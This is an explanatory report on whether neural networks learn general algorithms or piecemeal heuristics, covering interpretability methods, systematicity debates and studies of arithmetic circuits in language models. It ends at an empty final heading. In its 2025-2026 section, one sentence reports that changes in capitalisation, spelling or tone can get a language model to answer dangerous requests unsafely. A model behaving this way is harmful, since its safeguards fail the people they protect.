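# Whether neural networks learn mechanisms general enough to trust on new inputs

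## What the question is and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers show it inputs together with the right outputs and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its own outputs come close. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks trained mostly to predict the next word of a text. Nobody writes the procedure that a trained network follows, so nobody knows at the outset what it is, and two networks with the same test scores may follow very different procedures. Only some procedures also work on inputs unlike the training examples. Researchers have argued about whether networks learn such procedures since at least 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that only built-in structure could guarantee systematic behaviour.

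Two adding machines can agree on every sum in a test and still differ on a new one. The first looks up its answers in a table, which has an entry for each of the 5,151 pairs of whole numbers whose sum is at most 100. The second adds the way children learn to at school, column by column from the right, carrying as it goes. Both give the same answers for sums up to 100, so an examiner who tests only those sums cannot tell them apart. Given 60 + 41, the second machine returns 101. The first has no entry for that pair, so it might stop, return zero or return the nearest answer it has, depending on how its builder handled missing entries. The examiner can't work out which from the 5,151 correct answers, but can open both machines to see how each one adds and what the first does when an entry is missing.

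*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) puts the puzzle in a philosophical form taken from Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums fit "plus", but they fit "quus" equally well, where quus gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. For Barman and colleagues, a network's training data are like that person's past sums, and more test questions only make a finite record longer. Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that any fact about the person settles which rule they meant. With a network, researchers can at least read every number inside it and search for the branch at 57.

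A complete lookup table is still exactly right inside its range, so a network that replaces it has to be shown to be reliable there. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS-Xu uses large lookup tables to choose manoeuvres, and engineers have trained networks to replace the tables because networks are more compact. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compared the two state by state. In states where the table prescribed an avoidance manoeuvre, the networks matched it only about 57% to 70% of the time.

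People often want an answer for a case that no table covers. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who consults a model because her patient's illness is unusual. A score of 95% on a benchmark of diagnoses helps her less than it seems to, because to apply it she would have to know which past cases resemble this one. That depends on the disease, which she is trying to identify.

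### Inside a transformer

Most leading language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is the start of the token's residual stream, which passes through the whole network. The network is a stack of layers, each of which reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, the output of an early layer remains available to every later one. Queloz and Beckmann compare the stream to a table in a jury room where a new panel of jurors arrives each morning and must work only from the notes that earlier panels left there.

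Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier one, and the better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the example of "Golden Gate Bridge" in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. At "Bridge", a head can fetch what the network has recorded at "Golden" and "Gate". The MLP then works on one token at a time. It expands the token's list of numbers into a much longer list, suppresses the entries that fall below a threshold, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry in the long list is a neuron. MLPs combine what the heads have fetched and supply stored facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. After the last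 layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

A network has many more neurons than heads and MLPs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A single neuron therefore responds to many unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time has limited use.

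### How researchers look for a mechanism

In this report, a mechanism means the internal parts of a network, and their interactions, that cause a given behaviour. Researchers look for mechanisms by observing or changing the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on a particular input.

The standard tool for observing a network is the probe. A researcher records the activations *h* at some layer for many inputs, then trains a small separate model to predict a property of each input from its activations. The model typically has the form *ŷ = g(Wh + b)*, where *W* and *b* are learned. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. A probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with each word. The usual check, described in *Geometrically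 Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how much the information "present" in a model can differ from the information "used". The paper examined a probe for true and false statements in a nine-billion-parameter model. It ranked the model's internal features by their alignment with the probe, then by their influence on the model's behaviour, and the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%.

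Researchers call this kind of removal ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes setting an activation to zero from setting it to its average over many inputs. Both methods show whether the network needs a part, but not what information the part carries. To find that out, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace an internal state with the one from another input and observe the output. Activation patching is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

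*PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second and swaps in the saved state at one layer and one token. If the output moves towards "Paris", that state contains enough information about the difference between the prompts to shift the output. Cirillo and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a network that classifies sounds. They took the output of the first layer's MLP on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and inserted it while the network processed a recording of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed.

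Patching usually changes one place at a time, and if two parts matter only jointly, changing either alone may reveal little. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much single-site patching can miss in idealised models. When the connection between sites is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), it misses 30% of the dimensions of the class of interactions the paper considers with two sites, and 71.4% with five.

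Researchers use many such interventions, or faster approximations to them, to assemble a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components that accounts for most of its behaviour on one task. They usually check that performance drops without the circuit and that the circuit alone reproduces it. Passing these checks does not show that the circuit is the only one for the task or that it contains a single mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under stated assumptions about redundancy in the network, one task can have several circuits that share few connections and all preserve accuracy. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted a circuit from the model GPT-2 using an even mixture of two tasks, completing a sequence and working out who receives something in a sentence. That circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks, on a scale where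 0 is the score of a model with the relevant information removed. The circuit for sequences alone scored −0.47 on the other task, so anyone who saw only the mixed circuit and its good score would mistake two procedures for one.

### What counts as a new input

For decades, researchers normally tested a network on a random part of the data that they had held out of training. The test examples were new but of the same sort, as when a network trained on sums below 100 is tested on other sums below 100. Inputs are out of distribution when they differ from the training data in some specified way. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, express this formally by factoring the probability of an input *x* and its right answer *y* as *p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)*. In the case that matters most here, *p(x)* changes and *p(y|x)* does not. For example,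 the same network could be tested on 60 + 41, which is outside the range it was trained on but follows the same rules of addition.

The definition includes "in some specified way" because a network can cope with one kind of novelty and fail on another. One kind is a new combination of familiar parts. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on two operations, one that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR) and one that moves the first letter to the end (PPLEA). With two steps there are four possible sequences. Models that had practised three of them solved 0.01% of the problems in the fourth, against 100% on sequences they had practised. Not every network fails this way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that a model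 trained on composed tasks beat a counterpart without that training on every shifted input structure tested, although by uneven margins.

Inputs can also be longer than any in training. The addition models that Barman and colleagues tested had near-perfect accuracy on inputs up to their training length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Or the format can change while the task stays the same, such as when a sum is written in words instead of digits.

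Rarely visited states are harder to spot, because an input that looks ordinary can lead to a situation that was rare in the network's training. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The experimenters withheld from training every game that began with one opening, a quarter of all possible games, and the network still produced legal moves in those games.

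The remaining kind is the broken correlation. In one common task, a model must say whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. Hupkes and colleagues report that in some datasets for this task, a word like "not" in the second sentence appears with the label "contradiction" so often that a model can score well without using the first sentence. Such a model fails on data where that link no longer holds, even if the sentences are short and their words familiar.

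A familiar type of mathematical guarantee cannot replace inspecting mechanisms in this example. Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected error on new data is at most the training error, plus *2BΔ*, plus a term that shrinks as the training data grow. *B* is the largest possible error on one input, and *Δ* measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Sums above 100 have no overlap with the training data, so *Δ* is 1 and the bound is at least *2B*, twice the largest possible error, which makes it true but useless. The bound also applies equally to the table and the carrying machine, because it depends only on their data and training errors.

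Developers of the largest models seldom publish the training data, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a test input is new. This is one reason controlled experiments use small networks. The strongest language models of late 2026 finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and have proved theorems that mathematicians had long left open, so one cannot judge their abilities from an old failure of a small network. But most evidence about mechanisms comes from much smaller models, such as those with one to four billion parameters that Li and Subramani examined.

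### When a mechanism counts as a general algorithm

A general algorithm applies the same steps to every input in a stated range, as the carrying machine does. A heuristic responds to a limited pattern in the input and is useful only where that pattern predicts the right answer. The model that answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not" is using a heuristic. Mechanisms inside real networks are seldom this easy to classify, but four working tests help.

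One test of a general mechanism is reuse, meaning that the same parts should do the work on different inputs. Queloz and Beckmann report that in the model Llama-3.1-8B, a group of 28 neurons handles ordinary sums and also questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month eight months after June, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and only later converts 14 into February. But how much reuse a researcher finds depends on how finely they divide the network. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and measured what share of each circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. The median was 88.6% when they counted whole heads and MLPs, and 3.9% when they counted neurons. The high figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, so the recurring parts may simply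 be ones the network needs for everything.

A general algorithm also works the same way whichever items fill a role. Barman and colleagues describe abstraction as replacing particular values with variables, and some circuits behave as if they contained variables. The induction head, a pair of cooperating attention heads, continues a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in the text, it completes a later "Harry" with "Potter", and it continues repeated strings of random tokens by the same steps, as Beckmann and Queloz explain.

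Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) have a theory of exactly what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, they give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, that is, both matched or both mismatched. If she compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, she should do equally well when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, she had learned to judge sameness of faces rather than sameness in general.

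The procedure should also keep working beyond the training range. This is the only test that doesn't require examining the network's internals, and it is the one Kripke's worry applies to directly, because success on six-digit numbers doesn't guarantee success on seven-digit ones. How a system fails is still informative. Barman and colleagues expect a system that has the rule to degrade gradually as memory or precision runs short, and they take a sudden collapse just past the training range as a sign that it never had the rule.

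Finally, a general algorithm is much shorter than a list of the cases it covers. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) formalizes this by defining a program *P* as having an "*f*-succinct" algorithm if *P* implements an algorithm whose size is at most *f*(size of *P*). The choice of *f* determines how short the algorithm must be. The work also suggests that a network with arbitrary parameters is not likely to have such an algorithm. But training does not produce arbitrary parameters, so whether a trained network has one must be determined case by case.

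All four are matters of degree and depend on the range. The carrying machine contains a small table of the hundred sums of two single digits, which is a modest saving compared with 5,151 entries. For sums up to a million, the full table would need about half a trillion entries, while the carrying procedure would be no longer than before. But a carrying machine with room for only three digits fails at 1,000, just as the table fails at 101. Queloz and Beckmann treat the soundness of a mechanism as graded, and as relative to a type of task, a domain and a range of cases. The claim "This network can add" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the maximum number of digits and the notation.

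## The view that only built-in structure guarantees systematic behaviour

In the 1980s, two views of the mind competed. In the older view, the mind works like a conventional computer, storing symbols and rearranging them according to their form. In the newer view, connectionism, the mind is a neural network whose units excite and inhibit one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older view, which they called classical, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their argument was about minds, but people who doubt that trained networks learn rules still start from it.

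Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The same rule lets it infer C from "C and D". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". The labels are only for the reader, and the machine would run the same way if someone swapped them. No part of the "A and B" node means A. To infer C from "C and D", the machine needs two more nodes and another connection, which it could easily lack.

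In a classical system, the symbol for a whole contains the symbols for its parts as constituents, and the machine's operations depend on how those constituents are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this difference from neural networks to argue that thought is systematic, that this regularity needs explaining, that symbols with constituents explain it, and that networks do not explain it unless they merely implement a system of symbols.

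### Thought is systematic

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book, which can leave gaps that native speakers don't have. A tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same claim about thinking, even in animals. They argued that it would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. It would be equally strange to find a person who could infer that John went to the store from a sentence listing him among two or four people who went, but not from one listing him among three.

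An older argument for symbols assumed that people could in principle understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could reject that assumption because brains are finite, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought nobody could plausibly reject systematicity.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents of compositionality insist that human language and thought are systematic only to a limited extent. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves conceded that idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are exceptions and that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) add in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that people's knowledge of the world distorts their judgements of whether an argument is valid, and that people struggle with sentences with deeply nested clauses.

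Defenders usually reply that having an ability is different from using it well every time. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example of someone who reacts differently to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and "Claire introduced Dan to Ed" because of a bad experience with a man named Bill. That person still understands both sentences. The reply is reasonable, but defenders of networks can use it too. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some network failures on long inputs may reflect limited memory. The premise looks safe for short sentences about John and Mary, but less safe for long or unusual ones.

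### The regularity needs an explanation

Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a population of minds whose language has four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is John, b is Mary and R is "loves", these include "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". A mind could store the four sentences as a list of unanalysed wholes, and Goodale and Mascarenhas think this is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language. Its behaviour would be perfectly systematic, because it could handle both aRb and bRa.

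But the list does not explain why every mind in the population has all four sentences. A mind that works by lists could have any of the 16 possible combinations of those sentences, including none. A mind with a rule that puts R between any two names it knows can have only four of these combinations: no sentences, aRa alone, bRb alone, or all four sentences. If every mind that knows both names has all four sentences, the rule explains why, whereas it would be a coincidence if minds worked by lists.

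Behaviour can be evidence of structure, provided that the test includes something the speaker could not have memorised. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, proposed by the philosopher Gareth Evans. His toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised each sentence separately. They behave the same on all 100 sentences, as the two adding machines did on sums up to 100. Evans suggested introducing a new sentence, Fz, which combines a familiar predicate, F, with a new name, z. The speaker with the rule should then also understand Gz and Hz, while the other has only learned one more sentence.

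### Symbols with constituents explain it

Suppose that English allows any sentence of the form noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase. Then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are both sentences, and anyone who has mastered the pattern must be able to form both. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that the words must contribute roughly the same meaning in both positions, which makes systematicity depend on compositionality.

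The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa accepted that connectionism fails to explain systematicity, but argued in *Explaining Systematicity* (1997) that the classical theory fails by the same standard. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his counterexample, a symbol machine with the words John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversed sentences, so it is not systematic. It is still compositional, because the meaningful parts of each sentence and their arrangement fix the meaning of the whole.

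Aizawa compared the classical theory's position to Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could explain this only by adding an assumption that tied the two planets' motions to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system it follows from the basic layout, because both planets orbit inside the Earth's path. A classical theorist who adds that the program permits every swap is likewise making an assumption that does not follow from the basic theory. Giving the machine a recursive grammar, one whose rules can apply to their own output, does not solve the problem. Such a grammar might guarantee that a machine that can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, but not that John and Mary can change places in the sentence.

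Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that someone could contrive a symbol system with gaps, and claim only that symbol systems are systematic "by default". To block a swap of names, a designer has to divide the names into those that may come first and those that may not, which makes the rules strictly more complicated. This reply is sensible, but it concedes that built-in structure doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. The argument also then depends on which solution is simplest, and by their own account the simplest solution for a four-sentence language is a list. Which solution a network learns would therefore depend on how much it has to learn, which solutions its training makes more likely, and its architecture.

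Aizawa's example also shows that a system with symbols isn't systematic unless it has a rule that works the same way whichever name fills the position. Having such a rule is one of the working tests for a general algorithm.

### Networks do not, unless they implement symbols

According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, connectionists treat the contents of a mind as a list, which can contain any collection of items. A network with a node for aRb therefore may or may not have one for bRa. A connectionist could decide to build only networks that have both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this stipulates what needs explaining. They argued that something must ensure that every network with one node also has the other, and the only mechanism they knew of that could do so was a classical one.

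Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a classical system. An ordinary computer, for example, is physically a network of switches that processes symbols. But if the brain's network does the same, they argued, connectionism describes the hardware and does not challenge the classical theory of thought. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected networks that don't implement a classical system to be good at statistical inference, such as guessing a verb's past tense from the sound of its ending.

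A network that implements the right symbolic procedure is as reliable as that procedure, within the limits of its hardware. This would reassure someone deciding whether to rely on the network, even though "mere" implementation disappointed people who wanted a new theory of the mind.

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) attacked the assumption that connectionists do without structured representations, citing numerous attempts to build them into networks. Smolensky (1990) presented the most fully worked-out scheme in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, having begun the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

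To see the problem he was solving, let John be the pair of numbers (1, 2) and Mary the pair (3, 1). A network that adds the two gets (4, 3) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the sum doesn't show who loves whom. Separate features for "John as agent" (the one who loves) and "John as patient" (the one who is loved) would distinguish the sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected that two such features have no more in common than any other two.

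Smolensky represents the position, or role, as a list of numbers too. He binds a filler *f* (here, a person) to a role *r* by multiplying every number in *f* by every number in *r*, which gives a grid called the tensor product, *f ⊗ r*. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

*s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …*

Let the agent role be (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). The table omits the verb for simplicity, and a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

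| Sentence | Agent binding | Patient binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1) / (2, 2) | (3, −3) / (1, −1) | (4, −2) / (3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (3, 3) / (1, 1) | (1, −1) / (2, −2) | (4, 2) / (3, −1) |

The sums differ, although both sentences use the same numbers for John and Mary. The network recovers the agent of "John loves Mary" by multiplying each row of the sum by (½, ½) and adding the results. The top row gives 2 − 1 = 1 and the bottom row gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which are the numbers for John. To recover the patient, it uses (½, −½) and gets 2 + 1 = 3 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which are the numbers for Mary. The same two operations on the other sentence's sum return Mary as the agent and John as the patient.

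This works because (½, ½) gives 1 when combined with the agent role and 0 with the patient role, so Mary drops out. Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role, and recovery is exact, as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

A simpler network might use the role vector itself to read the grid, and then overlapping roles interfere. If the agent's role is (1, 0) and the patient's is (0.6, 0.8), reading out the agent returns John plus 0.6 times Mary, or (2.8, 2.6). The interference grows with the number of bindings. For random role vectors of *N* numbers each, Smolensky estimated that the total interference equals the signal at roughly √(π(*N* − 1)/2) + 1 bindings, or about 13 when *N* = 100. He considered the estimate very conservative, but a network that stores real constituents this way would still have a limit on the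 number of bindings it can handle.

Smolensky showed that a network can hold constituents and recover them, but he designed the representation by hand and did not show that networks would learn to do this. He wrote that the learning methods of the time did not seem powerful enough for a network to find such a representation for language by itself. He also thought that a network that merely implemented symbols would be "just as brittle" as the symbolic programs of the day, so he wanted networks to process these structures by weighing many soft constraints in parallel rather than by applying rules one after another.

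### Which claim trust depends on

People in this debate often confuse three claims: that a network *can* behave systematically, that a particular network *does*, and that any network of its kind *must*. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted from the start that a network can, but this doesn't show whether any particular trained network does. They denied that networks must, because nothing in the architecture rules out unsystematic behaviour. If Aizawa is right, having symbols doesn't rule it out either.

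Trusting a network on new inputs requires that it behave systematically on inputs nobody has tried. Its architecture doesn't have to guarantee this, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's stronger condition demands. Someone who relies on an adding machine that carries digits needs a reason to think it will handle the next sum, and knowing its mechanism can supply one, even if an engineer could have built a lookup table from the same parts. Similarly, if a network applies one operation to whatever name fills the agent role, and if that operation runs and controls the output, then a network that handles aRb will handle bRa. This guarantee applies only to that network and comes from what it learned.

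Even if built-in structure guarantees systematic behaviour, that behaviour need not be correct. A network that always reversed who loves whom would be perfectly systematic, but it would misinterpret every sentence of the form "X loves Y" unless X and Y were the same person.

Systematicity also comes in degrees. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles new combinations of words only if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can handle a word in a new grammatical position, for example by understanding "Mary loves John" after meeting "Mary" only as an object. Evidence that a network is weakly systematic gives little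 reason to trust it on inputs that require strong systematicity.

Vegner and colleagues also distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations, the internal structures that Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about. They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and must choose which of two other pairs, one matching and one mismatched, resembles it. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal understood "same" and "different", until others showed that some animals were responding to how much variety each set of items contained. Failure can also mislead, because a child who fails a test may be distracted, and a network may contain systematic representations that a later part of the network spoils before they reach the output. Vegner and colleagues therefore recommend both careful tests and inspection of the network's internals.

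### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that systematicity is "not simply a behavioral notion". A mind with all four sentences of the toy language has generalised perfectly, but its success doesn't explain why minds like it would always have all four. They therefore reject claims that networks have met the 1988 challenge by scoring well, including Lake and Baroni's claim for their training method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). They are right that good scores don't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. But to trust one particular network, it would be enough to explain how that network works, even if other networks with the same architecture had gaps.

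Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, make the challenge easier to test. They point out that a training method that reliably produced compositional networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single such network would not, because they never said that one was impossible. Woydt and colleagues think nobody has found such a method yet. It would also give developers some reason to trust a new network before examining it.

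Eponon and colleagues go further and call the failures architectural. They regard remedies such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as similar to Ptolemy's additions, because they patch the behaviour without making it follow from the design. But Aizawa's argument also applies to symbol systems, so it cannot show that networks in particular are at fault. Eponon and colleagues also cite models that solved competition problems but failed when they had to chain two grade-school problems, which is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Users may also need no more than a patch that works reliably over a known range.

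Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now show the behaviour that people once took as evidence for symbols in the mind. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in training. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early model, generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols a role, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and how it solves it. Logic and grammar may describe the problem, while a network describes how a mind approximates the solution.

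They argue that networks do behave systematically, not that the architecture guarantees it. They report that newer architectures still failed to generalise systematically when trained on perfectly systematic data, and they credit the improvement to scale and to training that gives networks practice at making new combinations. They also acknowledge exceptions. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, and they call this behaviour "more piecemeal than systematic".

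## The view that language models rely on many small heuristics

Architecture alone does not guarantee systematic behaviour, so a network's reliability depends on what it learned in training. On one view, a language model mostly learns small heuristics, each useful for some inputs, and answers by adding up their effects. The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes a very general version of this view, in which networks generalise when they can combine heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. People who hold this view accept that models solve new problems, but doubt that one general procedure explains the successes.

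### Why training might favour heuristics

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For one answer the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose a model has to complete "226 − 68 =" and starts by giving equal probability to every whole number from 0 to 999. Its loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and each rule it then learns about the answer lowers the loss immediately. If it learns that the answer lies between 150 and 180, 31 candidates remain and the loss falls to 3.4. Learning that the answer is even cuts the loss to 2.8, and learning that the tens digit is 5 cuts it to 1.6. If the model also learns that the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, only 158 remains and the loss falls to 0.

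A half-built algorithm, unlike a heuristic, may not lower the loss. If a network subtracts the columns correctly but nothing connects the result to the output, the loss stays at 6.9 and training does not reinforce the subtraction. But a network could also learn the subtraction one column at a time, and each finished column would then lower the loss just as a heuristic does.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) measures how much a partial rule helps. Its networks predict rows of black and white cells, where each new cell depends on at most three "parent" cells in the row before. Under Rule 150, a cell is black if an odd number of its parents are black, so when the parents are random, knowing only two of them doesn't help predict the cell. Under Rule 110, five of the eight possible combinations of parents give black, so always guessing black is right 62.5% of the time, and 75%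 of the time when the middle parent is black. The paper suggests that Rule 110 is easier to learn because these partial predictions help the network learn the full rule.

A fairly good solution learned early can also keep a network from finding a better one. Windows on Theory's *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (2021) compares two datasets that a network could represent equally easily. In one of them, a straight line already classifies the points well, and training finds that line and then has trouble moving away from it.

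### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism of arithmetic in four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt had two whole numbers, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. To find the circuit, they used only prompts that the model answered correctly and in which both numbers and the answer were each a single token. They concentrated on Llama3-8B, which got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right when both numbers were at most 300.

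They began with activation patching on "226 − 68 =", inserting the output of one attention head or MLP at one token from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They scored the effect as the average of two relative changes, the rise in the probability of 38 and the fall in the probability of 158:

*E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]*

Here *P* is a probability before the replacement and *P\** the probability after it.

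In the arithmetic circuit, the first MLP adds information about each number at that number's token. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last token, the equals sign. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at that token build the answer, and a probe could read the answer accurately only at that token in those layers.

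To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside it with their averages. The circuit scored 0.96, where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every component's activations replaced in this way. The score is a proxy for accuracy, based on the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit.

A circuit made of whole MLPs shows where the model calculates but not how. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched single neurons, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Each of these neurons fires on some pattern in the input and has a fixed output that raises certain logits. Their combined support for an answer *r* is roughly

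*S(r) = Σₙ aₙ vₙ(r)*

where *aₙ* is how strongly neuron *n* fires and *vₙ(r)* is how much its output favours *r*. For example, one neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. It can't separate 158 from 157. Other neurons support other sets of numbers, and the model answers 158 if that number ends up with the highest total.

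The researchers sorted the neurons into five types of heuristic by looking at what made them fire.

| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or result within an interval | A result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or result with a given remainder | A result divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | Digits in particular places | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
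| Identical operands | Two equal numbers | In subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | A few unrelated results of a division | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and often pass information to later layers instead of directly promoting an answer. An automatic procedure compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that each heuristic should cover, and counted an overlap of at least 60% as a match. It matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator to at least one heuristic.

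Two ablation experiments tested whether the model depends on these neurons in the way the labels suggest. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, such as "the first number is even". Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. The model still got most answers right, partly because other heuristics supported the same answers. In the second, the researchers listed the heuristics that should apply to a prompt and switched off the neurons that matched them best. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The second result is stronger evidence because the researchers used only the labels to predict which neurons the model needed for a given sum.

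They also asked why the model sometimes fails. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the sums it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, which is evidence against the explanation that too few heuristics cover them. However, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those sums. Some neurons do not fire on every input that fits their pattern, and some favour the right answer only weakly.

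Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000 of its training. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and at each stage the ones already present accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristics' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the heuristics did not replace an earlier method. But at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly, and a model that is good at arithmetic may develop differently.

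### How far the labels can be trusted

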